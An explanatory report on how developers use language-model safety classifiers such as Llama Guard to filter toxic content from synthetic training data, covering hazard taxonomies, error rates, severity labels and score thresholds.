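# Filtering toxic content from synthetic training data with language-model safety classifiers

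## What is being filtered, and why use a language model to do it?

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting how a very large body of text continues. For years people wrote nearly all of that text, such as web pages, books, forum posts and code. A growing share, called synthetic training data, now comes from other language models. The model that writes this data is called the generator, or the teacher when another model trains to imitate it. The model that learns from the data is called the student. Some of what generators write is violent, hateful, sexual or encouraging of self-harm, and developers generally want to find it before the student trains on it. There are millions of examples, too many for people to read, and the reading is expensive and hard on those who do it. Developers therefore give most of the job to another language model, called a safety classifier,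 which labels each text safe or unsafe under a written policy.

### Text that models write for other models

The most familiar kind of synthetic data is the instruction-response pair, which consists of a request like one a user might type and an answer to it. Developers use these pairs mainly in post-training, the later and smaller stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Real to Synthetic*, generated a million instructions. They started from 1.92 million real conversations in seven public datasets and kept the 29,000 most demanding user requests as seeds. For each seed, they found a related web page and had a model describe who might have asked the question and why. They then reversed the process, giving a model a new web page and having it describe a user with a motive and write what that user would ask. For a page about thyroid biopsies,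 for instance, the model described a medical researcher who wants to design a better diagnostic test.

The same idea is now applied to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes about 18 million templates drawn from real user queries and fills them in from human-written documents, producing billions of pairs.

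The other kind of synthetic data produced in bulk is web text that a model has rephrased. For example, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) uses one prompt to turn a page into a full article with the same content in Wikipedia-style English, "regardless of its original content or formatting". Small models can do this with little compute, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) credits rephrasing with better coverage and diversity than asking a large model to write from scratch. FinePhrase, the dataset from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), contains 486 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers also generate whole dialogues, often with one model playing the user and another the assistant.

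### How toxic content gets in

Some toxic content enters synthetic data through the seeds. Zhu and colleagues drew their seeds from seven datasets, including WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. WildChat's creators have labelled toxic prompts and masked personal details, but *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), which annotated the dataset's story-writing requests, still found erotic, explicit and toxic material to be prevalent. A generator that imitates such requests will produce more of them. When a model rewrites web text, the source page serves as the seed, and a model told to preserve the content will also preserve a hateful argument, though it may remove the slurs and improve the grammar.

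How often a generator produces harmful text also depends on its own training. Most commercial assistants have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but this safety training leaves gaps. *GR-SAP* (2026) used safety-trained models to write both harmful queries and the replies to them, and still needed a second model to find the replies that were hazardous. A generator with little safety training will produce harmful text more often.

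Training a model to role-play can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to play 95 different characters. Its average refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, and villainous characters did worst. Data pipelines more often assign a character through the prompt, without fine-tuning, and there is less evidence about that case. The paper found that unsafe guidelines in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) cut refusals on another test from 91.40% to 63.30%, but it reports no refusal figure for a character description alone. Earlier studies cited in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that assigning a persona can increase toxic output, and that generated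 conversations can contain threats in neutral-sounding language, which surface measures of toxicity may miss.

Developers generate some toxic text deliberately. A student model can hardly learn to refuse the kinds of requests that are missing from its training data, and a classifier needs examples of what it should catch. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) lists KoTox, a set of 39,000 toxic Korean instructions with outputs, built to teach models to refuse. In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues at IBM generate adversarial prompts and pair them with safe replies. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a safety classifier trained entirely on synthetic data, with roughly 328,000 samples, 40% of them unsafe. The company generated the unsafe samples with the open model Mixtral and its own "uncensored" models, then reversed the usual filtering by discarding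 cases where the generator had refused or written something harmless.

Such text can be hard to get. For the Polish classifier in *Baszta* (2026), the developers asked a commercial model for self-harm prompts, but the provider's content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests. They assembled the rest from templates of verbs, targets and contexts.

A harmful request followed by a good refusal may be one of the more useful examples in a dataset, but a filter that looks only for alarming words will delete it.

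Zhu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on their million instructions, and it flagged 4.32%. Most of that (3.60 percentage points) fell under "Specialized Advice", which they interpret as questions that need careful answers more than as harmful requests. No other category reached 0.2%. These figures include the classifier's errors, but they suggest that ordinary data usually contains a small amount of bad material and a larger amount that is debatable.

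### One example, from prompt to verdict

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 short conversations about everyday disputes. The generator receives a seed ("my neighbour's dog barks all night") and a persona, a bitter man who has given up on being polite. It writes a message in his voice asking how to shut the dog up for good. It then writes a reply in the same tone, which recommends poisoned meat and explains how to prepare it.

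The pipeline sends the pair and the policy to the safety classifier, which returns a verdict of "unsafe", the category "criminal planning", and a score of 0.91. The pipeline drops the pair because its score is above the developer's threshold of 0.5. The same question could have stayed in the training data if the answer had suggested earplugs and a call to the council.

That example introduces most of the terms used in this report. The *safety classifier* is the model that classified the pair. A language model fine-tuned for this job, like Llama Guard, is called a *guard model*. An ordinary chat model with the policy in its prompt can also be a safety classifier, but it is not a guard model. The *hazard taxonomy* is the list of categories and their definitions, including "criminal planning". The *policy* is the set of rules for what to exclude within each category, such as excluding instructions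 for poisoning a dog but allowing a vet's account of the symptoms. The *threshold* is the score at which a pair is filtered out, which was 0.5 in the example; with a threshold of 0.95, the pair about poisoned meat would have gone into the training set.

The remaining terms describe errors across the whole batch. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 conversations are actually unsafe, and the classifier flags 250, of which 150 are unsafe.

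| Measure | Definition | In the invented batch |
|---|---|---|
| False-safe rate | unsafe examples labelled safe, out of all unsafe examples | 50 / 200 = 25% |
| False-unsafe rate | safe examples labelled unsafe, out of all safe examples | 100 / 9,800 ≈ 1% |
| Precision | truly unsafe examples among those flagged | 150 / 250 = 60% |
| Residual rate | unsafe examples among those kept | 50 / 9,750 ≈ 0.5% |

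The first and last rows describe the same 50 conversations. The filter misses a quarter of the bad examples, and the filtered data is 99.5% clean. A developer who publishes only the second figure reveals little about the classifier, because the data was 98% clean before filtering.

Precision also depends on how rare the bad material is. If both error rates stay the same but only 20 of the 10,000 conversations are unsafe, the classifier catches 15 of them and wrongly flags about 102 others, so precision drops from 60% to about 13%. Large web corpora are in roughly this position. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) rechecked 975 documents that a classifier had rated severely harmful, and confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration lookups, chemical safety sheets and source code.

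### From word lists to models that read a policy

Developers filtered training text long before they had guard models, at first with lists. A URL blocklist drops every page from a listed site, which is quick but of little use for synthetic data, because a generated conversation has no web address. A word list drops every document that contains a forbidden word.

The best-studied case is C4, a collection of English web text from 2019 on which Google trained its T5 model. Its makers deleted any page containing a word from a public list of obscenities, originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without that step and examined the roughly 30 million documents it had removed. In a sample of 100,000 of these, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other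 clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues also point out that it could not catch hateful text that avoids the listed words.

Small toxicity scorers came next. Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, scored short texts from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", roughly meaning a rude or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion. It used a learned model to score the whole text instead of just checking whether a word was present, and developers could choose their own threshold. It was also free and fast. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 29 papers that used it to filter training corpora.

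Perspective scored text without its context, so it could rate counterspeech as hateful. In Jigsaw's early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. One abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing each change, and when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Filtering the same dataset at the same threshold could therefore give different results from one year to the next. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

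A bigger problem for filtering generated conversations was that developers could not change the tool's definition of "toxic". Perspective had no category for self-harm, for example, and a developer who needed one could not add it. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) made the same criticism of existing moderation services in general, and added that none of them judged a user's request separately from the assistant's reply. They instead fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 10,000 labelled prompts and responses. The model takes the categories and their descriptions as part of its input, so a developer can change the filter by editing that text. Developers can also reword the instructions to have the model judge either the request or the reply, which is necessary for a dataset full of harmful requests and good refusals.

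Many others have followed, among them Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has no default policy, so users must supply one. Hartmann and colleagues argue that these classifiers only shift the choice of definition to whoever writes the policy prompt, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. That seems right, but people can at least publish, compare and correct a written policy, which they could not do with the definition implicit in Perspective's weights.

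The older tools are still used as first stages because they need little computation. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from pre-training data, a document goes to a small trained classifier only if it contains at least two blocklisted terms. That classifier stage took an estimated 0.83% of the computation spent on training the model. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing post-training data, starts with a small open toxicity scorer. Its example settings keep texts that score below 0.1 and remove those above 0.5, and a language model can provide a second check on the rest. Not every developer filters each type of harm separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual material and personal data from the pre-training corpus, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

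### Filtering data and blocking live outputs

Meta built Llama Guard to check messages between users and chatbots. Developers now also run the same models on datasets. *ThinkSafe* (2026), for example, ran its safety examples through Llama Guard 3 before releasing them. Because the two jobs differ, a setting that works well for one can work poorly for the other, even with the same classifier.

A live filter delays a reply while someone waits for it, which favours small, fast models. Filtering a dataset is less urgent, so a developer can use a larger, slower model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, suggests that a developer might run a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard in production and a 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma offline. The proceedings also give a second reason to use different models, which is that if the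 same classifier does both jobs, it will miss the same kinds of content in the finished product that it missed in the training data.

The errors also have different consequences. A live filter that wrongly blocks an answer leaves a person with a legitimate question unanswered, whereas the generator can replace an example that a data filter wrongly removes. Misses are more serious in training data, because the student may learn a bad example and repeat it to anybody, while a live miss puts one bad answer in front of one user. One bad example among a million probably does little, but fine-tuning on role-play data was enough to cause the fall in refusals that Zhao and colleagues measured, and *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a safety benefit from removing unsafe pictures from the training data of image generators. These differences are reasons to set a lower threshold for flagging data than for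 flagging live traffic, even though more harmless examples will be discarded.

Wrongly removing examples does little harm, however, only if the errors are scattered across the data. C4's word list removed 30 million documents, including a large part of what some communities had written. Filtering synthetic data can cause a similar problem. If Zhu and colleagues had deleted everything that Llama Guard 3 flagged, they would have lost about 43,000 of a million instructions, which is a tolerable loss overall. But about 36,000 of those were requests for specialised advice, and a student model that never trains on such questions will still have to answer them.

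## How are hazard taxonomies structured, and where do they draw the line?

An instruction to remove violent text doesn't specify which violent text to remove. A history of the Thirty Years' War, a crime novel and a message urging someone to hit a neighbour all deal with violence, but most developers would delete only the message. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues therefore wrote both a hazard taxonomy and a policy, which they call "risk guidelines", to draw the line within each category. They note that two identical taxonomies could still have policies that draw the line in different places.

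The closest thing to a shared standard for both parts is AILuminate, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILUMINATE*. MLCommons, a nonprofit that brings together companies and universities to build benchmarks, designed it to grade chatbots rather than to clean training data. The benchmark sends chatbots thousands of prompts meant to provoke bad answers, and an ensemble of models marks the replies. But the standard also affects training data indirectly, because Meta and others have trained guard models on versions of the MLCommons categories, and developers run those models over datasets.

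### Twelve categories in three groups

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical hazards | nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual hazards | specialised advice (electoral, financial, health, legal); sexual content |

MLCommons intends the physical and nonphysical categories as a minimum for every chatbot. A developer can leave out the two contextual categories, because they cover content that is harmful in some products but harmless or even wanted in others. For example, a developer would filter sexual content when training a homework tutor but might keep it when training an assistant for romance novelists.

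The MLCommons list of hazard categories has been fairly stable. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presented a draft with 13 categories and tests for seven of them. MLCommons now describes a family of benchmarks that all use the current 12 categories, including a draft test of how well chatbots resist attempts to get around their safety training.

In half of the categories, those on crimes, weapons and self-harm, a reply generally may describe the subject or give information about it, but may not enable, encourage or endorse the act. The rule for child sexual exploitation is stricter, and a reply may not even describe the abuse.

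A few categories depend on facts that the text does not contain. Defamation requires a statement that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation; people who died at least 25 years ago do not count. Privacy covers sensitive information that is not already public. A classifier can detect from the text alone that a reply encourages theft, but not whether an accusation against a local councillor is false. In synthetic data, it may also be unclear whether the councillor exists.

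### Where the line falls in four categories

The violent crimes category includes terrorism, murder, assault, kidnapping, child abuse and cruelty to animals. Suppose a generated reply summarises a news story about a man who punched someone for jumping a queue, and ends with "good for him". The summary is acceptable, but "good for him" endorses an assault, so a strict annotator would mark the reply as a violation, while a lenient one might take the comment as a throwaway joke.

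Under the hate category, a reply may not demean or dehumanise people because of their sensitive personal characteristics, but it may do so because of their profession, politics or criminal record. "Estate agents are parasites" is therefore acceptable. "Pensioners are too dim to drive" is a harder case, since annotators could disagree about whether age is a sensitive characteristic. Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's classifier, does not list age as a protected characteristic, but the same entry also forbids "negative stereotypes", which could cover the remark.

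AILuminate also has no category for plain rudeness or swearing. It counts threats and intimidation as nonviolent crimes. But a dataset could have no violations in any of the 12 categories and still be full of insults, so a developer who wants a polite assistant needs another rule.

Sexual content is unacceptable if it is pornographic or engages the user in erotic chat. Information about sex, encouragement of consensual sex and clinical descriptions are acceptable. A generated love story in which a married couple undress before the scene cuts to breakfast is neither clinical nor pornographic, and the definition leaves such cases to the annotator's judgement. The scene would probably pass, but Llama Guard 4 might remove it because it forbids "erotic descriptions" as well as explicit ones.

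The suicide and self-harm category covers suicide, self-injury and disordered eating, but only where the harm is intentional. Under this category, replies may encourage risky activities done for other reasons, and the standard gives smoking and extreme sports as examples. If a user wants to lose weight before a wedding and the reply suggests eating only soup for a fortnight, it probably does not count as encouraging self-harm, because the aim is to look good in photographs. The reply could still be unacceptable as health advice if it lacks a disclaimer. Annotators do not have to decide which category a bad reply belongs to, only whether it is unacceptable under any of them.

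### Rules for hard cases

Ghosh and colleagues add eight rules to help annotators reach the same verdict. Under one rule, annotators judge the reply and read the prompt only for context and signs of the user's intent. For example, if a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house to steal a television, the request is harmful, but a refusal is an acceptable reply.

Another rule lets a chatbot share common knowledge, meaning information that is generic and too indirect to act on, about as freely as a search engine does, unless the user has shown malicious intent. Some material, such as bomb-making recipes, stays forbidden however easy it is to find. Obscure or non-public information that would help someone commit a crime is also forbidden, and so is combining available facts into a plan of action. The ban on combining facts matters for generated text because a language model can easily turn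 scattered facts into a list of steps.

Characters in a story may say things that the assistant may not. A chatbot should not encourage anyone to rob a bank, but if a user asks for a scene with two robbers, one can urge the other to do it. The exception covers encouragement but does not address instructions, so the rule against uncommon knowledge would presumably still apply if a character explained a method that would really work. A similar exception allows hate in educational and documentary contexts, provided that the text treats the victims with respect.

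Two of the rules need some thought before a developer applies them to training data. Under the first, annotators tend to mark truly ambiguous content as benign and send a case for review only if they cannot decide. That is a fair way to grade a chatbot, but a data filter can be stricter. Under the second, annotators judge specialised advice by whether it includes a disclaimer and ignore its accuracy. A reply with the wrong dose of a medicine is acceptable in this category if it tells the reader to consult a doctor, while a reply with the right dose and no disclaimer is not. Training on data filtered this way would teach a student model to add disclaimers but would do little to make its advice correct.

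### From six categories to thousands

Other developers have divided the same ground differently.

| Taxonomy | Violence, hate, sex and self-harm | Some other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023): 6 | violence and hate together; sexual content; suicide and self-harm | guns and illegal weapons; controlled substances; criminal planning |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4: 14 | violent crimes; hate; sex crimes; child exploitation; sexual content; self-harm | defamation; elections; specialised advice; code interpreter abuse |
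| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (2025): 23 | violence; threat; harassment; hate; sexual; sexual (minor); suicide and self-harm | profanity; malware; manipulation; "needs caution"; "other" |
| AprielGuard (2025): 16 | toxic content, which includes hate and incitement to violence; adult content; self-harm under persuasion and manipulation | misconceptions; risky financial practices; influence operations |

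Meta moved towards the MLCommons categories in steps. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* has 11 categories. It puts drugs and guns under nonviolent crimes and adds privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the next version used 13 hazards from MLCommons and added abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents Llama Guard 4, which has the same 14 categories, as the company's latest safeguard model.

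NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) takes its 23 categories from the dataset in *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 12 core categories. When an unsafe example fitted none of them, annotators chose "other" and described the hazard in their own words. The researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine more categories. "Other" and "needs caution" bring the total to 23. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) keeps this taxonomy and also accepts policies that users write.

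*AprielGuard* took its 16 categories from SALAD, an earlier safety benchmark. Each category pairs a "should not" line with a "can" line. Under adult content, for example, a model should not display sexually explicit material but can discuss sexuality and consent for education. Unlike a category name alone, each pair specifies what the classifier should leave alone. The taxonomy devotes several entries to misinformation and business conduct but has no separate category for violence or self-harm, so a developer counting self-harm examples would have to pick them out of "persuasion and manipulation".

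The earlier poisoned-meat conversation would probably be unsafe under all four taxonomies, but the labels would differ. In the first Llama Guard, criminal planning is only for text that fits no other category, so an annotator who regards harming a dog as violence would choose "violence and hate". Llama Guard 4 lists animal abuse under violent crimes. The Nemotron model can return several labels, and might give violence, criminal planning and illegal activity. For AprielGuard, "illegal activities" seems closest. The number of examples labeled violent in the same dataset would therefore depend on the classifier used.

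More categories can improve the basic safe-or-unsafe verdict. *AEGIS2.0* compared versions of a classifier with and without the nine finer categories, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall (the share of unsafe examples that the classifier catches) are high. The finer categories raised the average F1 from 0.787 to 0.803. The score rose on three of the four tests but fell from 0.789 to 0.759 on the fourth, a set of prompts from OpenAI. The paper attributes the gain to one of the test datasets, which contains phishing, malware and other risks that the core categories don't cover.

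Hazard taxonomies vary widely in size. A government agency's taxonomy in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) has three main categories, one of which is political content, because a public body's chatbot must not seem partisan. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 28 categories from an existing benchmark, and *SingGuard* (2026) divides 27 categories into more than 80 finer types. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) has 2,940 subcategories and generates training examples for each one, but the finished model gives much coarser labels.

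### Separating the discussion of harm from its promotion

Web pages and rephrased articles often report on harm without promoting it. The word "describe" in *AILuminate* exempts them, but a classifier with only two labels can easily mistake discussion of a harm for promotion of it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of text its own label. A page is *safe* if it has nothing to do with a harm, *topical* if it discusses the harm neutrally or critically, and *toxic* if it promotes or facilitates it. The paper applies these labels separately to hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. For hate and violence, a history of riots is topical and a page calling for attacks on an ethnic group is toxic. For self-inflicted harm, clinical guidelines on eating disorders are topical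 and a forum that celebrates anorexia is toxic.

Mendu and colleagues labelled a million pages from each of three web datasets. In C4, they found that 2.1% of pages were toxic and 6.8% were topical. In FineWeb, a newer filtered collection, 3.9% were toxic and 10.6% were topical. A filter that removed everything on a sensitive subject would delete roughly three topical pages for every toxic one, including much of the news, health and law content.

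Mendu and colleagues made the labels with TTP, a long prompt for GPT-4o, and tested it on 491 pages that two experts labelled by hand. For the toxic label overall, precision was 0.87 and recall was 0.79. TTP did less well on hate and violence, where precision was 0.73 and recall was 0.61, so it missed almost four in ten toxic pages in that category. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that report hateful statements or violent incidents without approving of them, which the topical label is meant to keep from being marked toxic. For self-inflicted harm, precision was only 0.59, but the test set had just 12 toxic pages of that kind, so the figure could easily be far off.

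Running GPT-4o over a whole web crawl would be expensive, so they also trained HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier with 149 million parameters, on 253,000 pages labelled by TTP.

| Toxic label | TTP precision | TTP recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
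| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| All harms | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

HarmFormer looks slightly better overall, but its scores measure agreement with TTP, including TTP's mistakes, while TTP's scores measure agreement with the experts. Even by that easier standard, HarmFormer missed more than half of the toxic pages on hate and violence, and most of its false alarms were again reporting pages. Both test sets contain a far higher share of toxic text than the open web, so the precision figures do not apply to a raw crawl.

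The prompt did not transfer well to other models. Recall fell to 0.55 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and to 0.23 with the open model Gemma 2 27B. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the wording on GPT-4o and expected weaker results on other models. A developer who copies the three definitions but uses another model has to test the prompt again on that model.

The scheme works well enough to use for pornography but is still weak for violence, where the difference between reporting and approving matters most. It might work better on synthetic data, because the pipeline can give the classifier the prompt behind each text, showing, for example, that the prompt requested a news report. Mendu and colleagues did not test this.

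### Severity levels

The three labels separate discussion from promotion, but a crude insult and a call for murder get the same label if both count as toxic. A severity scale ranks texts by how harmful they are, so a developer can delete the worst and treat the rest differently. The classifier's score usually measures the model's confidence that a text breaks the policy, not how severe the harm is. A mild but unmistakable insult can score 0.99, and a veiled threat can score 0.6.

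Developers grade different things. HaloGuard assigns a risk tier to each policy file, so the grade applies to a whole subject, while LinguaSafe, a multilingual set of test prompts, grades individual prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba that adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. The label covers text whose safety may reasonably differ with the context or policy, so it indicates possible disagreement more than moderate harm. NVIDIA's "needs caution" label serves much the same purpose for ambiguous text.

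The middle label can greatly change a measurement. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3Guard to check 49,620 replies from each of three Arabic language models.

| Model | Unsafe only | Unsafe and controversial |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Fanar 2 | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Karnak 1 | 9.1% | 19.8% |

Counting controversial replies as bad at least doubles the share of bad replies, and almost triples it for ALLaM 2. A developer who filters data with such a classifier has to decide how to treat the controversial category, and anyone comparing two filtered datasets needs to know what each developer decided.

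### What goes wrong when taxonomies are merged

Developers often train or test a classifier on a combination of datasets with different labels. They have to translate every label into a single taxonomy, which usually loses some information.

Abdelnasser and colleagues lost information when they mapped several collections of harmful prompts onto the MLCommons categories. X-Safety has 14 categories, some of which describe a type of harm and others a style of attack, such as asking the model to play a role. Ten of the 14 had no MLCommons equivalent and went into "others". The team discarded LinguaSafe's severity grades because they did not fit a safe-or-unsafe scheme. Another dataset scored each prompt on several kinds of harm, and the team kept only the kind with the highest score. They also dropped the specialised advice category, because they did not trust current guard models to check whether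 a reply contains an adequate disclaimer.

Broad categories are hard to split. When a source dataset had only a general sexual label, Abdelnasser and colleagues had two models reread the prompts to separate sex crimes, child exploitation and legal sexual content. Merging categories is easier but cannot be undone. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) combines the 12 AILuminate hazards into seven so that each has enough training examples. To compare its results with AILuminate, it expands each of the seven back into all the hazards it contains, a conversion the paper calls lossy. For example, if one group combined privacy and defamation, the expanded label would include both even when the text contained only one.

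Comparisons between taxonomies can also make a classifier look more exact than it is. *AEGIS2.0* reports that its models identify the right category with up to 94% accuracy. For data labelled under OpenAI's taxonomy, the researchers grouped overlapping categories into themes and accepted any answer within the right theme. This is a reasonable way to check whether a model has roughly understood a text, but it would not support a precise count of hate speech.

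Categories with matching names can still have opposite rules. AILuminate treats voting as a subject for specialised advice and rejects a reply that gives an election date without a disclaimer, even if the date is right. Llama Guard 4's elections category forbids factually incorrect information about voting, so it allows a correct date without a disclaimer. It rejects a wrong date followed by "please check with your local election office", which AILuminate's rule accepts. Merging the two sets of labels would therefore train a classifier on contradictory examples.

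### Chat rules applied to other kinds of text

Most of these policies are written for exchanges in which a user asks something and an assistant answers. Many texts in synthetic training data do not have that form, and in others the form is misleading.

A generator that rewrites a web page about aspirin in the style of Wikipedia may give the usual dose without advising readers to see a doctor. The same text could fail AILuminate's rule on specialised advice if it were a chat reply. Meta's rule is broader and forbids content that "contains specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", with no exception for disclaimers. This helps explain why most of what Llama Guard 3 flagged in the million instructions from Zhu and colleagues was specialised advice. A company might reasonably want its chatbot to avoid such advice, but that is a poor reason to delete a question or an article from training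 data.

An exemption for fiction works only if the classifier can tell that the text is fiction. AILuminate's example begins with a user asking for a scene about bank robbers. A passage from the middle of a generated novel has no such request, and may contain only one man urging another to rob a bank. The category descriptions for Llama Guard 4 have no exception for fiction. HaloGuard addresses part of the problem by listing legitimate neighbouring uses in each policy file and marking the subjects for which the classifier must also learn figurative language. Violence is marked because people say things like "traffic is killing me", but chemical and nuclear weapons are not.

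Safety data deliberately pairs harmful requests with good refusals, so a pipeline that gives each conversation only one label may throw out the refusals it was supposed to collect. *AEGIS2.0* had people label whole conversations, which meant that a harmful question followed by a refusal could be labeled unsafe even though the reply was fine. The researchers therefore had three language models label the replies separately. A classifier trained without those labels had F1 scores of 0.511 and 0.521 on replies in two test sets, while every version trained with them scored above 0.75 on both.

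Some rules make sense only in a live conversation. Under the first Llama Guard's policy, if a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that does not link to health resources is inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". This is a cautious rule for a chatbot talking to a stranger, but in a generated story it would classify a friend's support as inappropriate if the friend sat up all night with someone and never mentioned a helpline.

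Developers can avoid many of these problems by writing a policy for the kind of text they have. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks which supplements might lower cholesterol. The Nemotron 3.5 model treats the question as unsafe under its default policy and as safe under a custom one that allows general health advice. The model does not follow every custom policy equally well. On a benchmark with rules for different organisations, it scored 0.81 out of 1 for a book publisher and 0.86 for film production. When it reasoned before answering, the publisher score was 0.82 and the film score fell to 0.73.

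A classifier needs a new test when its policy changes, but developers often skip it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that they usually train and test guard models under one fixed policy, even when they advertise the model as configurable. The paper trains its own image classifier on one of five policies and tests it on others that the model has not seen. A developer filtering stories or articles can run a smaller version of this test by labelling a few hundred examples under the rewritten policy and checking whether the classifier agrees with the labels.

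## How does a language model turn a policy into a verdict?

A guard model is a language model, so it works by continuing a text. To get a verdict, a developer puts the policy and the example into one prompt, worded so that the next word should be either "safe" or "unsafe". A program then reads that word and often the probability the model assigned to it.

### One call to Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues prompt the first Llama Guard with a four-part template. The first part gives the task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The second lists the numbered categories and describes what is and isn't allowed in each. The third contains the conversation, and the fourth sets the output format. The model's first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories.

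In the Llama Guard paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" when the task is to assess the user, and "unsafe" followed by "O3", the code for criminal planning, when the task is to assess the assistant. Only the wording of the task in the template changes between the two calls. Later versions use the same kind of output. NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4 shows a call in which a user asks how to make a bomb, and the model returns "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons.

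A developer can change the policy by editing the prompt only if the model uses the categories listed there. To encourage this, Inan and colleagues altered their training examples. In some, they deleted random categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they deleted every category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them. After this training, the model should label the reply about the tiger "safe" if the prompt lists only sexual content and self-harm.

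A developer can also test one category at a time by leaving only that category in the prompt. This gives a separate score for each category, but checking 14 categories takes 14 calls per example.

### From the first word to a score

Before a language model writes anything, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more likely the token. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard, so a program can take their two logits, z_s and z_u, ignore all the others, and convert them into a score between 0 and 1:

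p(unsafe) = exp(z_u) / (exp(z_s) + exp(z_u))

Suppose z_s is 2 and z_u is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the score is 2.72 / 10.11, or about 0.27. A pipeline with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the example, and one with a threshold of 0.2 removes it. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 12 and 11 would give the same score.

If the model always writes the likelier of the two words, a developer who reads only the word is using a threshold of 0.5 without having chosen it. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier for prompts in Bangla whose developers used 348 labelled prompts to find a threshold that balanced missed harm against false alarms. They settled on 0.43 and kept a second setting of 0.35 for uses that need to catch more harm. Prompts below the threshold still go to review if the classifier gives none of its labels a probability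 above 0.55.

### Four designs and what they cost

Llama Guard is a guard model fine-tuned on labelled examples. A developer can instead give the policy to a general model, a reasoning model trained to apply any policy it receives, or a small model trained to do the same without writing out its reasoning.

A fine-tuned guard model is usually small and outputs only a token or two, so it takes little compute to run. It handles new categories less reliably. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on prompts that OpenAI had labelled under a different taxonomy, using a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories and two to four examples of each. These small gains suggest that most of the performance came from what the model had already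 learned about harm in general.

If editing the prompt is not enough, the developer can label examples of the new category and train the model further. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

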